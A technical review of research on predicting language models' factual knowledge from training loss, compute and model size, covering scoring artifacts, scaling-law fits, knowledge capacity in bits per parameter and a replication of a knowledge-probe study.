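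The correlations are this strong partly because loss falls and knowledge rises throughout almost any training run. The three models also fell on the same curve, which is better evidence that loss predicts knowledge. At a loss of about 2.0, for instance, the points for different models on the TriviaQA graph were indistinguishable. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against compute instead, the models followed separate curves on most tasks. Among a further 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, those with equal loss also scored about equally, whatever their size.

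On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning, all three models stayed near 25 percent, the result of guessing, until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Scores on two mathematics tests and a Chinese exam began to rise at about the same loss. Someone who tested only models with a higher loss would have seen rising TriviaQA scores and no progress on MMLU.

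The shared curve depends on using the same training data. Du and colleagues kept the text, the tokenizer and the basic model design fixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead compared models trained on two different collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group appeared better.

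These findings fit the token example. Models trained on the same text see the same mixture of facts, grammar and everything else, so models with the same loss tend to have learned similar amounts of each, but this no longer holds when the mixture changes.

More recent work supports the link within these limits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes models of several sizes trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Small models answer almost no TriviaQA questions correctly, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead, and used similar measures for mathematics and programming. Averaged over several tasks, these measures fell on a single curve against general loss for all the runs. This shows that general loss predicts loss on correct answers well, but it doesn't show how many of those answers a model would produce.

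### How scoring rules hide smooth progress

A model can become steadily more likely to give the right answer while its score stays the same. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how this happens in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests.

These predictions start from the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, because the correct answer has to beat each of them. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4. It is right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6.

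On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the researchers measured the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the probability that a family of models gave each correct answer. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they recalculated the probabilities over only the listed options, that share fell to 40 percent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other tests showed similar patterns.

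Averaging over many questions does not fully solve this problem. A wrong option affects the score only when its probability is close to the correct option's, so changes in the wrong options' probabilities do not simply cancel out. To predict the score, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of the most likely wrong option on each question changes with compute. This is difficult because larger models often give more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options.

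Du and colleagues tried two graded scores on MMLU, which give partial credit for the probability a model puts on the right answer. The flat stretch remained, with neither score improving on guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that one of these scores, the Brier score, did not restore the link with compute. Such scores can stay flat because a model can assign more probability to the text of the correct answer long before it can distinguish that answer from the wrong ones.

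Open questions such as TriviaQA's have no list of wrong answers, which removes one source of irregularity in the scores. A model still gets no credit for a likely correct answer if it assigns another answer a higher probability. But Du and colleagues used more than 11,000 questions, so the overall score changes smoothly even though each answer switches abruptly from wrong to right.

Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39 percent, followed a simple curve against loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit. The tasks cover many abilities, so the share may differ for factual tests, but the result is a good reason to check the trend on each test before extending it.

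Some of the prediction failures came from the testing method. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was clearer with a wider range of models.

### The reported stall in OPT and Pythia

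In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) makes the strongest claim that knowledge stops improving while loss keeps falling. Marín tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on what Marín classes as a knowledge task stayed between 19.2 and 20.4 percent, while loss fell by 31 percent, from about 3.1 to 2.1. Arithmetic scores rose from 2.4 to 31 percent over the same range. Marín concludes that scaling these models beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters brings minimal gains in knowledge-intensive uses.

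The choice of questions seriously weakens this conclusion. The knowledge task was 250 MMLU questions in college mathematics, high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, which test calculation and proof much more than memory for facts. *Scaling Language Models* found that Gopher gained a great deal on general knowledge but did worse than smaller models in a few subjects, including abstract algebra and high-school mathematics.

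The scores are also too close to guessing to show a ceiling. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points on 250 questions, so a score of 20 percent is within two standard errors of chance. Marín interprets the low scores as a learned bias toward wrong answers. A simpler possibility is that the models favoured one letter. A model that always answers "B" gets a score equal to the share of questions whose answer is B, regardless of the model's size.

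Even the falling loss may have little to do with mathematics. If Marín measured it on the answer letter, losses of 3.1 and 2.1 correspond to typical probabilities of about 4.5 and 12 percent for the correct letter. Both are below the 25 percent that a model would give by splitting its probability evenly among A, B, C and D. The improvement could therefore come from learning that a letter should follow, without getting better at picking the correct one.

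Du and colleagues note that even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that models cannot handle questions with lettered options until they have several billion parameters. To avoid this problem, the researchers compare the probabilities that models assign to the full text of each answer.

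Marín's results are also inconsistent. In a separate experiment that swapped parts of two OPT models, the unmodified models scored 50.0 and 43.8 percent on MMLU, more than double their scores in the main test. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests it used very few questions.

OPT's accuracy on factual questions did not rise steadily with model size. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) reports that the model with 30 billion parameters answered only 11 percent of questions correctly, no better than smaller versions, while the model with 66 billion parameters answered around 30 percent correctly. The models received no example questions, and the form of the prompt can greatly affect scores. The largest GPT-3, for instance, scored 14.6 percent on Natural Questions without examples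 and 29.9 percent with 64.

The best explanation for Marín's result is that the scores were near chance and the test mostly measures mathematics, so the result is no good evidence of a ceiling on factual knowledge. GPT-3's TriviaQA score more than doubled between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, the range in which Marín's conclusion implies little gain. Marín stresses that the experiments date from January 2024 and may not apply to other models.

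### Fitting scores in two steps

If scoring rules hide progress, a forecaster can first predict a model's loss on correct answers, then convert that loss into a score. Bhagia and colleagues tested this method on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion.

The researchers first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size on four different amounts of text. The text came from the same mixture used to train the large models. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute for the two large models.

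For every test, the researchers then measured how well each small model predicted the correct answers. They expressed the result as a loss per byte and fitted it with a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on correct answers, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that differ for each test. With these constants, the forecaster can predict L for a planned model from its N and D.

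The other step converts answer loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Accuracy rises as loss falls when a is positive and k is negative. L₀ is the loss at the steepest point of the curve, b is the score of a very weak model, and a + b is the score of a perfect one. The researchers fitted this curve to about 1,400 points, including versions saved partway through each training run. They averaged neighbouring versions to reduce noise and left out the first tenth of every run. They also added a point for a perfect model, with zero loss and 100 percent accuracy, because the ladder might contain no model good enough to show where the curve levels off.

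An error in the predicted loss affects predicted accuracy most on the steep part of the curve. For example, on a hypothetical test with a = 1, b = 0, k = −6 and L₀ = 0.9, a predicted loss of 0.80 gives an accuracy of 64.6 percent. If the real loss is 5 percent higher, at 0.84, accuracy is 58.9 percent, so the forecast was almost 6 points too high. Near the top of the curve, the same relative error lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 95.3 percent at a loss of 0.40 to 94.7 percent at 0.42.

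On the eight multiple-choice tests, the complete method's accuracy predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller OLMo model and 4.2 points for the larger one. They were within 2 points on four tests, including MMLU, but much less accurate on the ARC science questions, where the method overestimated the loss and therefore underestimated the score. An error of 4 points is small compared with a score of 70 percent, but a forecaster usually wants to know the gain. On TriviaQA, a tenfold increase in size raised GPT-3's score by 12 to 25 points, so a 4-point error would be between a sixth and a third of the gain.

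### One step or two?

When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, their average errors were more than 30 points. In experiments at Apple, however, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025) found that a direct fit predicted the performance of larger models better than a two-step fit. They argue that a two-step fit adds the errors of one step to those of the other.

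For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they used

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Ten times the compute divides the negative logarithm of accuracy by 10^α. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero.

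The formula was fitted to models that used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.7 points on WebQuestions, both closed-book tests. A more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend once, had a larger error on TriviaQA (4.2 points) but a smaller one on WebQuestions (0.3 points). So the best formula can differ even between two tests of the same kind.

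The disagreement with Bhagia and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because their forecasts had to extrapolate much further. The largest model in their ladder used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the OLMo models they forecast used about 80 and 200 times as much. The OLMo models also trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, far more than any model in the ladder. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a direct formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out models. A direct fit with a suitable formula can evidently work for a modest extrapolation. The two-step fit has better evidence for forecasts at a hundred times the compute, although only on multiple-choice tests.

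### Signs of a bad fit

A curve's close fit to existing models is weak evidence that it will predict the score of a larger model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of training and used them to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, every curve explained over 90 percent of the variation in the early scores, but the curve based on loss missed the final score by about 9 points, while one based on a measure tailored to the test missed by 0.3. Across all the tests, typical errors were 5.9 points for loss, 5.5 for compute and 2.4 for the tailored measures.

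A more useful check is to leave out the largest available model and try to predict it. The GPT-3 scores make this easy to try. Each curve in the next table passes exactly through the TriviaQA scores of the models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and extends to the one with 175 billion:

| Type of curve | Predicted score (percent) | Real score (percent) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against the logarithm of compute | 86.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
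| S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent | 81.6 | 71.2 | 10.4 |
| Krajewski and colleagues' formula | 78.2 | 71.2 | 7.0 |

All three predictions are at least 7 points too high, and they differ by up to 8 points even though they start from the same two scores. When reasonable curves disagree this much, a forecast should include the full range of their predictions, though here that range would still have missed the actual score. None of the curves accounts for the largest GPT-3 having 13 times as many parameters as the next largest but no more training text.

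A curve fitted to automatic scores on a faulty test also needs a ceiling well below 100 percent, or it will eventually predict scores that the test cannot give. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Of these, 20 were correct but worded differently, 20 were correct but missing from the answer key, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Correcting for these problems brought their model's accuracy to 57.8 percent, compared with automatic scores of between 32 and 37 percent for the largest T5 models.

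Noise in a small model's loss late in training can indicate which tests will be hard to forecast for a larger model. Bhagia and colleagues took the last ten saved versions of one small model and measured how much its answer loss varied on each test. Tests with more variation tended to have larger forecast errors for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.82. A forecaster can run this check before the large training run and drop the tests where the loss varies too much, or widen their error ranges.

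Badly tuned small models can also spoil a fit. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried up to 256 combinations of settings at each size, for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. It found no reliable relation between size and loss when using the best of 4 or 16 combinations. A relation appeared with the best of 64 but gave poor predictions, and it was accurate only with the best of 256.

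Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The smallest models in a carelessly tuned ladder therefore tend to do worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

### Compute and accuracy across developers

Forecasters outside AI companies often cannot train a series of small models of increasing size, so they have to compare released models. Denain (2025) made such a comparison for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On the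 hardest questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, the increase was about 17 points, with much more variation between models.

These figures don't isolate the effect of compute. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older ones with the same compute because developers had improved their data and methods. If newer models also tend to use more compute, the slope includes some of that improvement. The trend also leaves out several of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Both tests reward reasoning, so the 12 points on GPQA Diamond cannot be treated as a gain in factual knowledge.

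Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a larger collection of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the score that the best models, rather than average ones, reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that scored above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the best scores kept rising at the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models would have underestimated later scores.

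## Dividing compute between model size and training data

A developer can use the same training compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on much more. Training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters and halving the tokens leaves compute roughly unchanged. The two models may still learn different amounts, because the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, while the training text determines which facts appear and how often.

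### Measuring knowledge in bits

Nobody can count the facts in a large collection of web text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on biographies they had generated for up to 20 million imaginary people. They drew each person's details at random, which let them calculate exactly how much information the text contained.

The unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. A detail with 200 equally likely values carries log₂(200), or 7.64 bits. The full version of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) lists the number of possible values for each detail:

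| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this adds no information because it follows from the employer. The model does have to learn which of the 160 million possible names appear in the set. For a set of 10 million people, this adds log₂(16), or 4 bits, per person, bringing the total to about 516 million bits.

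A trained model may know only part of this. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate what it has stored with

bits stored = n × log₂(M / e^p₁) + n × log₂(S / e^p₂)

where n is the number of people, M the number of possible names and S the number of possible combinations of details. The loss on a name, added up over its tokens, is p₁, and p₂ is the same sum for the details. If a model has no idea about the details and treats all combinations as equally likely, e^p₂ equals S and the second term is zero. If it knows everything except which of two birth dates is right, p₂ is the natural logarithm of 2, and it has stored 46.6 of the 47.6 bits. Because the formula uses only the tokens that carry facts, it avoids the main weakness of the average loss.

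Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times. The best models of every size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models learned nearly everything when the text contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 287 million parameters are enough for the 10 million people above. The result hardly changed with the depth or width of the model, the wording of the biographies or the length of the details. After some practice with questions, the models could answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

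With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might include 1,000 exposures to the capital of the United States.

They also changed the models and the training text:

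| Change | Effect on knowledge capacity |
|---|---|
| Storing each parameter in 8 bits after training | None |
| Storing each parameter in 4 bits after training | Falls to 0.7 bits per parameter |
| Llama or Mistral design instead of GPT-2, 100 exposures | 1.3 times lower |
| Mixture-of-experts design with 32 experts | 1.3 times lower |
| Seven tokens of junk for each useful token, 100 exposures | 20 times lower |
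| The same, with a marker in front of useful text | 2 times lower |

The junk result matters most for real training because much web text contains little worth remembering. Two developers with the same model size and compute could therefore get very different amounts of knowledge, depending on how well they filter their text. Junk does far less damage to facts that appear often. With 1,000 exposures of the useful facts, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in the junk-free run with 100 exposures.

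### Other estimates of capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The information in such strings is known exactly. To calculate how much of it a model had memorized, the researchers subtracted the information the model still lacked, which is the sum of minus log₂ of the probability it gave each correct token. They enlarged the set of strings until the memorized amount stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits.

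Models of different shapes had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 when trained with 32-bit parameters. Doubling the memory for each parameter increased capacity by only 9 percent.

The two estimates probably differ because the models did different tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to connect a name with a birth date across many wordings, while Morris and colleagues' models only had to continue a string they had seen in exactly that form. The 2-bit estimate is therefore more relevant for forecasting factual knowledge, and 3.6 bits is closer to a limit on everything a model can memorize.

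Even the same general method can give very different estimates of capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with randomly labelled data and another family of small models. The fitted capacity was 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on whether the line had to pass through zero. Capacity still grew roughly in proportion to model size, but the bits per parameter were less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure.

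Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted real facts instead of bits. Most of the facts came from a commercial table of 10 million companies, with fields such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts it could memorize, meaning that it reproduced at least 95 percent of them exactly.

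At a fixed number of passes through the facts, capacity rose in a straight line with model size. The researchers fitted the line to models with up to 38 million parameters, leaving out the embedding parameters, which represent individual tokens. It correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. More passes helped at first and then stopped helping:

C = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

Here C is the number of facts the model can hold, C* is the level that C approaches, and a and b are constants. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes, the number Allen-Zhu and Li used to reach 2 bits per parameter. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model could hardly meet the 95 percent standard on any set of facts.

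Lu and colleagues also found that models store related facts inefficiently. In one test, models had to learn each company's legal representative and, in reverse, the company that each person represents. Learning both directions of the same facts was as hard as learning two unrelated sets. Learning two companies' founding dates also did not help models learn the gap between those dates. Models saved space only when the related facts had the same form, such as a company's type and the code for that type. Real text states many facts in several directions, so models may use part of their capacity to store the same information more than once.

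### A capacity sum for 70 billion parameters

For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, the estimates give these totals:

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity (billion bits) | Capacity (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 252 | 31.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 140 | 17.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 70 | 8.8 |
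| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 56 | 7.0 |

A founding year between 1500 and 2025 carries about 9 bits, so 140 billion bits would hold about 15 billion such dates. Lu and colleagues estimate from a fitted line that memorizing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes. At that ratio, 70 billion parameters would hold only about 1 billion facts. Part of the gap comes from the smaller number of passes, and part from names and other long answers, which take more space than a year.

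All of these calculations extrapolate from much smaller models. The largest model in the biography experiments had 500 million parameters, and Chinchilla has 140 times as many. The random-string measurements used models with fewer than 7 million parameters.

Even so, a model of this size probably has enough capacity to answer ordinary questions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store. Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters, yet it correctly answered only 35.5 percent of Natural Questions, a benchmark whose answers annotators found in Wikipedia. Automatic scoring missed some correct answers, but not enough to explain most of the shortfall. Many of the facts must have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn them, or the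 model must have learned them but failed to recall them.

Reaching full capacity is also expensive. Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters has seen each of its facts 100 times and holds 1 bit per parameter. To reach 2 bits, it needs twice as many facts and must see each one 1,000 times, which takes 20 times as much text and 20 times the compute. The developer could instead divide the same increase evenly, making both the model and the set of facts about 4.5 times larger:

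| Plan | Parameters | Exposures per fact | Compute | Knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 100 | 1 | 70 billion bits |
| Same model, more text | 70 billion | 1,000 | 20 | 140 billion bits |
| Larger model, more text | 313 billion | 100 | 20 | 313 billion bits |

The larger model stores more than twice as much for the same compute. This calculation assumes that the developer can find 4.5 times as many facts and control how often each appears. Developers can do neither with real text, but the example shows why the compute total alone is not enough for a forecast.

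### Knowledge favours parameters and code favours data

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested the division of compute on real text in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. (The lead author is not the Roberts of the T5 experiments.) They trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Across all budgets, the models ranged from 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Within each budget, smaller models got more text so that 6 × N × D stayed the same. For each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and those to the right were trained on too little text.

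The researchers drew these curves separately for factual questions and computer code, using the loss on the correct answer. They used nine knowledge datasets and ten code datasets. The knowledge datasets came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and the MMLU subjects that depend on prior knowledge. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, they formed their hypotheses on nine of the 19 datasets and checked them on the other ten.

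They compared the model size at the lowest point of each curve with the size that gives the lowest loss on general text, which is the usual basis for choosing a size. Performance on knowledge questions was best with a larger model and less text, especially at the smaller budgets, while performance on code was best with a smaller model and more text. This held on every dataset, including those they had set aside when forming the hypothesis.

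This could reflect the mix of training text. The standard mix was 58 percent documents rich in facts and 20 percent documents containing code, so the models may have needed more text overall to get enough code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment at the smallest compute budget with other mixes. They varied the share of factual documents from 22 to 85 percent and, separately, the share of code from 11 to more than 80 percent.

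Part of the difference came from the mixture. The best model for code grew larger as the share of code in the text increased, and the same was true of knowledge and factual documents. But when the share of factual documents in one mixture equaled the share of code in another, knowledge still needed more parameters. Its best model size also rose faster as the share increased. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. Many programs follow the same rules, so a small model can learn the rules and apply them widely, whereas knowing one person's birthplace is little help in predicting another's.

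The text used to measure general loss also affects the choice of model size. At the smallest compute budget, changing this text shifted the best model size by more than 30 percent, and changing the training mixture shifted it by almost 50 percent. At the three largest budgets, changing the test text still shifted it by more than 10 percent. A developer who measures loss mostly on code will tend to choose a model that is too small for factual questions.

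The evidence is weaker for very large runs. The largest compute budget tested was about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and the optimal split for knowledge already leaned less toward parameters at the top of the range. The researchers varied the mixture only at the smallest budget. They also measured loss on the answers, so their results do not show how many more questions a larger model would answer correctly.

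### Knowledge and size in released models

Comparisons of released models cover a much wider range of sizes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI (2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from what the capital of Norway is to where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones are about Wikidata entries or the work of little-known computer scientists.

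Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models, which ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5, with about 1 trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the weakest reference model that could answer it, and tier 7 holds the questions that none of them answered. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right but a stronger one got wrong.

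In the current version of the paper, the fit for 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A tenfold increase in model size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. The formula gives 38 percent for 7 billion parameters, 54 percent for 70 billion and 69 percent for 700 billion. It accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

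The slope partly follows from the way Li built the test. Li sorted the questions into tiers based on the reference models' answers, so the first five of these models should answer roughly one-seventh, two-sevenths, and so on up to five-sevenths of the questions. They span a 2,000-fold range of sizes, so this alone implies about 17 points for each tenfold increase. The close fit of many other models is still good evidence that larger models know more rare facts. But a forecaster should not expect 15.9 points on SimpleQA or any other test. The gain varies even within Li's test, where a tenfold increase in size adds about 30 points in tier 4, 7 in tier 1 and 2 in tier 7.

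Li also compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

| Models | Number | Points per tenfold increase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93 | 15.9 | 0.910 |
| Dense | 52 | 15.1 | 0.875 |
| Mixture-of-experts, by total parameters | 41 | 14.5 | 0.667 |
| Mixture-of-experts, by active parameters | 41 | 14.4 | 0.412 |

Total parameters predict knowledge better than active parameters. Among released models with the same total, mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, mixture-of-experts models had slightly lower knowledge capacity than dense ones, but that experiment kept the training text the same, while the released models differ in age, text and developer.

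### The replication and the revised version

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention for estimating model sizes that developers keep secret. Li fitted the line to open-weight models, then read off the size that matched each undisclosed model's score. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. Soon after that version appeared, Lawrence Chan and Benjamin Sturgeon (2026) reran Li's published code in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*.

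Chan and Sturgeon flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by several established researchers. One geography question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

The scoring was a bigger problem. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that got 5 percent of a tier right and 60 percent wrong and declined the rest would score −55 percent. According to the paper, negative scores were left unchanged, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more on questions they cannot answer. Without the adjustment, average scores for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters fell from about 5 to −39 percent, while those for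 models above 500 billion fell only from 57 to 51 percent.

Raising the small models' scores flattens the line, which makes it overestimate the size of models beyond its end. For example, suppose a secret model scores 10 points higher than the largest known one. If a tenfold increase in size adds 15 points, the secret model should be 4.6 times larger. Without the adjustment, a tenfold increase adds 28 points, so the secret model should be only 2.3 times larger.

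When Chan and Sturgeon removed the flawed questions and the adjustment, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell almost tenfold. They present the 1.5 trillion figure only as a sign that the method is unreliable for this purpose, not as the model's true size.

Three of Li's findings held up in all of Chan and Sturgeon's checks. Scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of model size, total parameters predict them better than active parameters, and models of a given size have not improved over time. Chan and Sturgeon think the gap in R² overstates the advantage of total parameters, because most of the mixture-of-experts models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range tends to lower R². When Li predicted the size of models left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.69 with active parameters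 and 1.49 with total parameters. More convincingly, Chan and Sturgeon report that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones scores like a dense model with 600 billion parameters, not one with 37 billion.

Li then revised the paper in response:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | 1 point | None |
| Negative tier scores | Raised to zero | Cannot occur |
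| Questions used | 1,400 | 1,311 |
| Open-weight models in the fit | 89 | 93 |
| R² of the main fit | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| R² for total and active parameters | 0.79 and 0.51 | 0.67 and 0.41 |
| Estimated size of GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

Removing the penalty settles the dispute over negative scores, but a cautious model then gets no credit for declining to answer instead of guessing wrongly. The size estimates still depend heavily on the scoring rule. Under the rules tested in the later version, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters. The fit also has only two reference points above about 1 trillion parameters.

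Using the formula to predict a planned model's knowledge score from its size is safer than using it to estimate a model's size from its score. Li gives a 90 percent range for size of a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to about 8 points in either direction for the score. That range is wide compared with the 15.9 points that a tenfold increase in size adds, but it is narrow enough to be useful.

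### No gain over time at a fixed size

Developers have found ways to get better performance from small models, which raises the question of whether newer small models also know more facts. Performance relative to size can be measured as capability density, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's scores, divided by the number that model actually has. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law", which predicts that the highest capability density will keep doubling about every 3.3 months, the rate they reported.

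Li tested whether the densing law applies to factual knowledge by adding the release date to the fit, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. If it did, with the 3.5-month doubling time Li uses, scores at a fixed size should have risen by 1.29 points a month. The fitted increase was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent range from −0.04 to 0.33.

This result rules out anything like the densing law for these questions, but slow progress is still possible. A gain of 0.33 points a month would add 4 points a year, as much as making a model 1.8 times larger each year. Chan and Sturgeon repeated the analysis of the first version with adjustments for developer and model family, and without the models that had defined the tiers. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They add that Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover factual recall, so Li's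 result does not refute it for other abilities.

Other tests also show that, at a fixed model size, scores have risen quickly on questions that reward reasoning but hardly at all on questions of pure recall. Scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.58 on MMLU, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, although the SimpleQA figure comes from just ten models.

Chan and Sturgeon ask whether the densing law might simply reflect developers using ever more compute to train small models. If so, the extra compute has greatly improved reasoning scores at a given size but added few rare facts. Li's data can't confirm this because they don't include the amount of training text. Newer models may also store facts that they refuse to state.

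### Why compute alone predicts knowledge poorly

Training a small model on a great deal of text weakens the link between compute and knowledge, because compute keeps growing after most of the model's capacity is in use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla's, but at 2 bits per parameter it can hold only 16 billion bits, compared with Chinchilla's 140 billion. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much.

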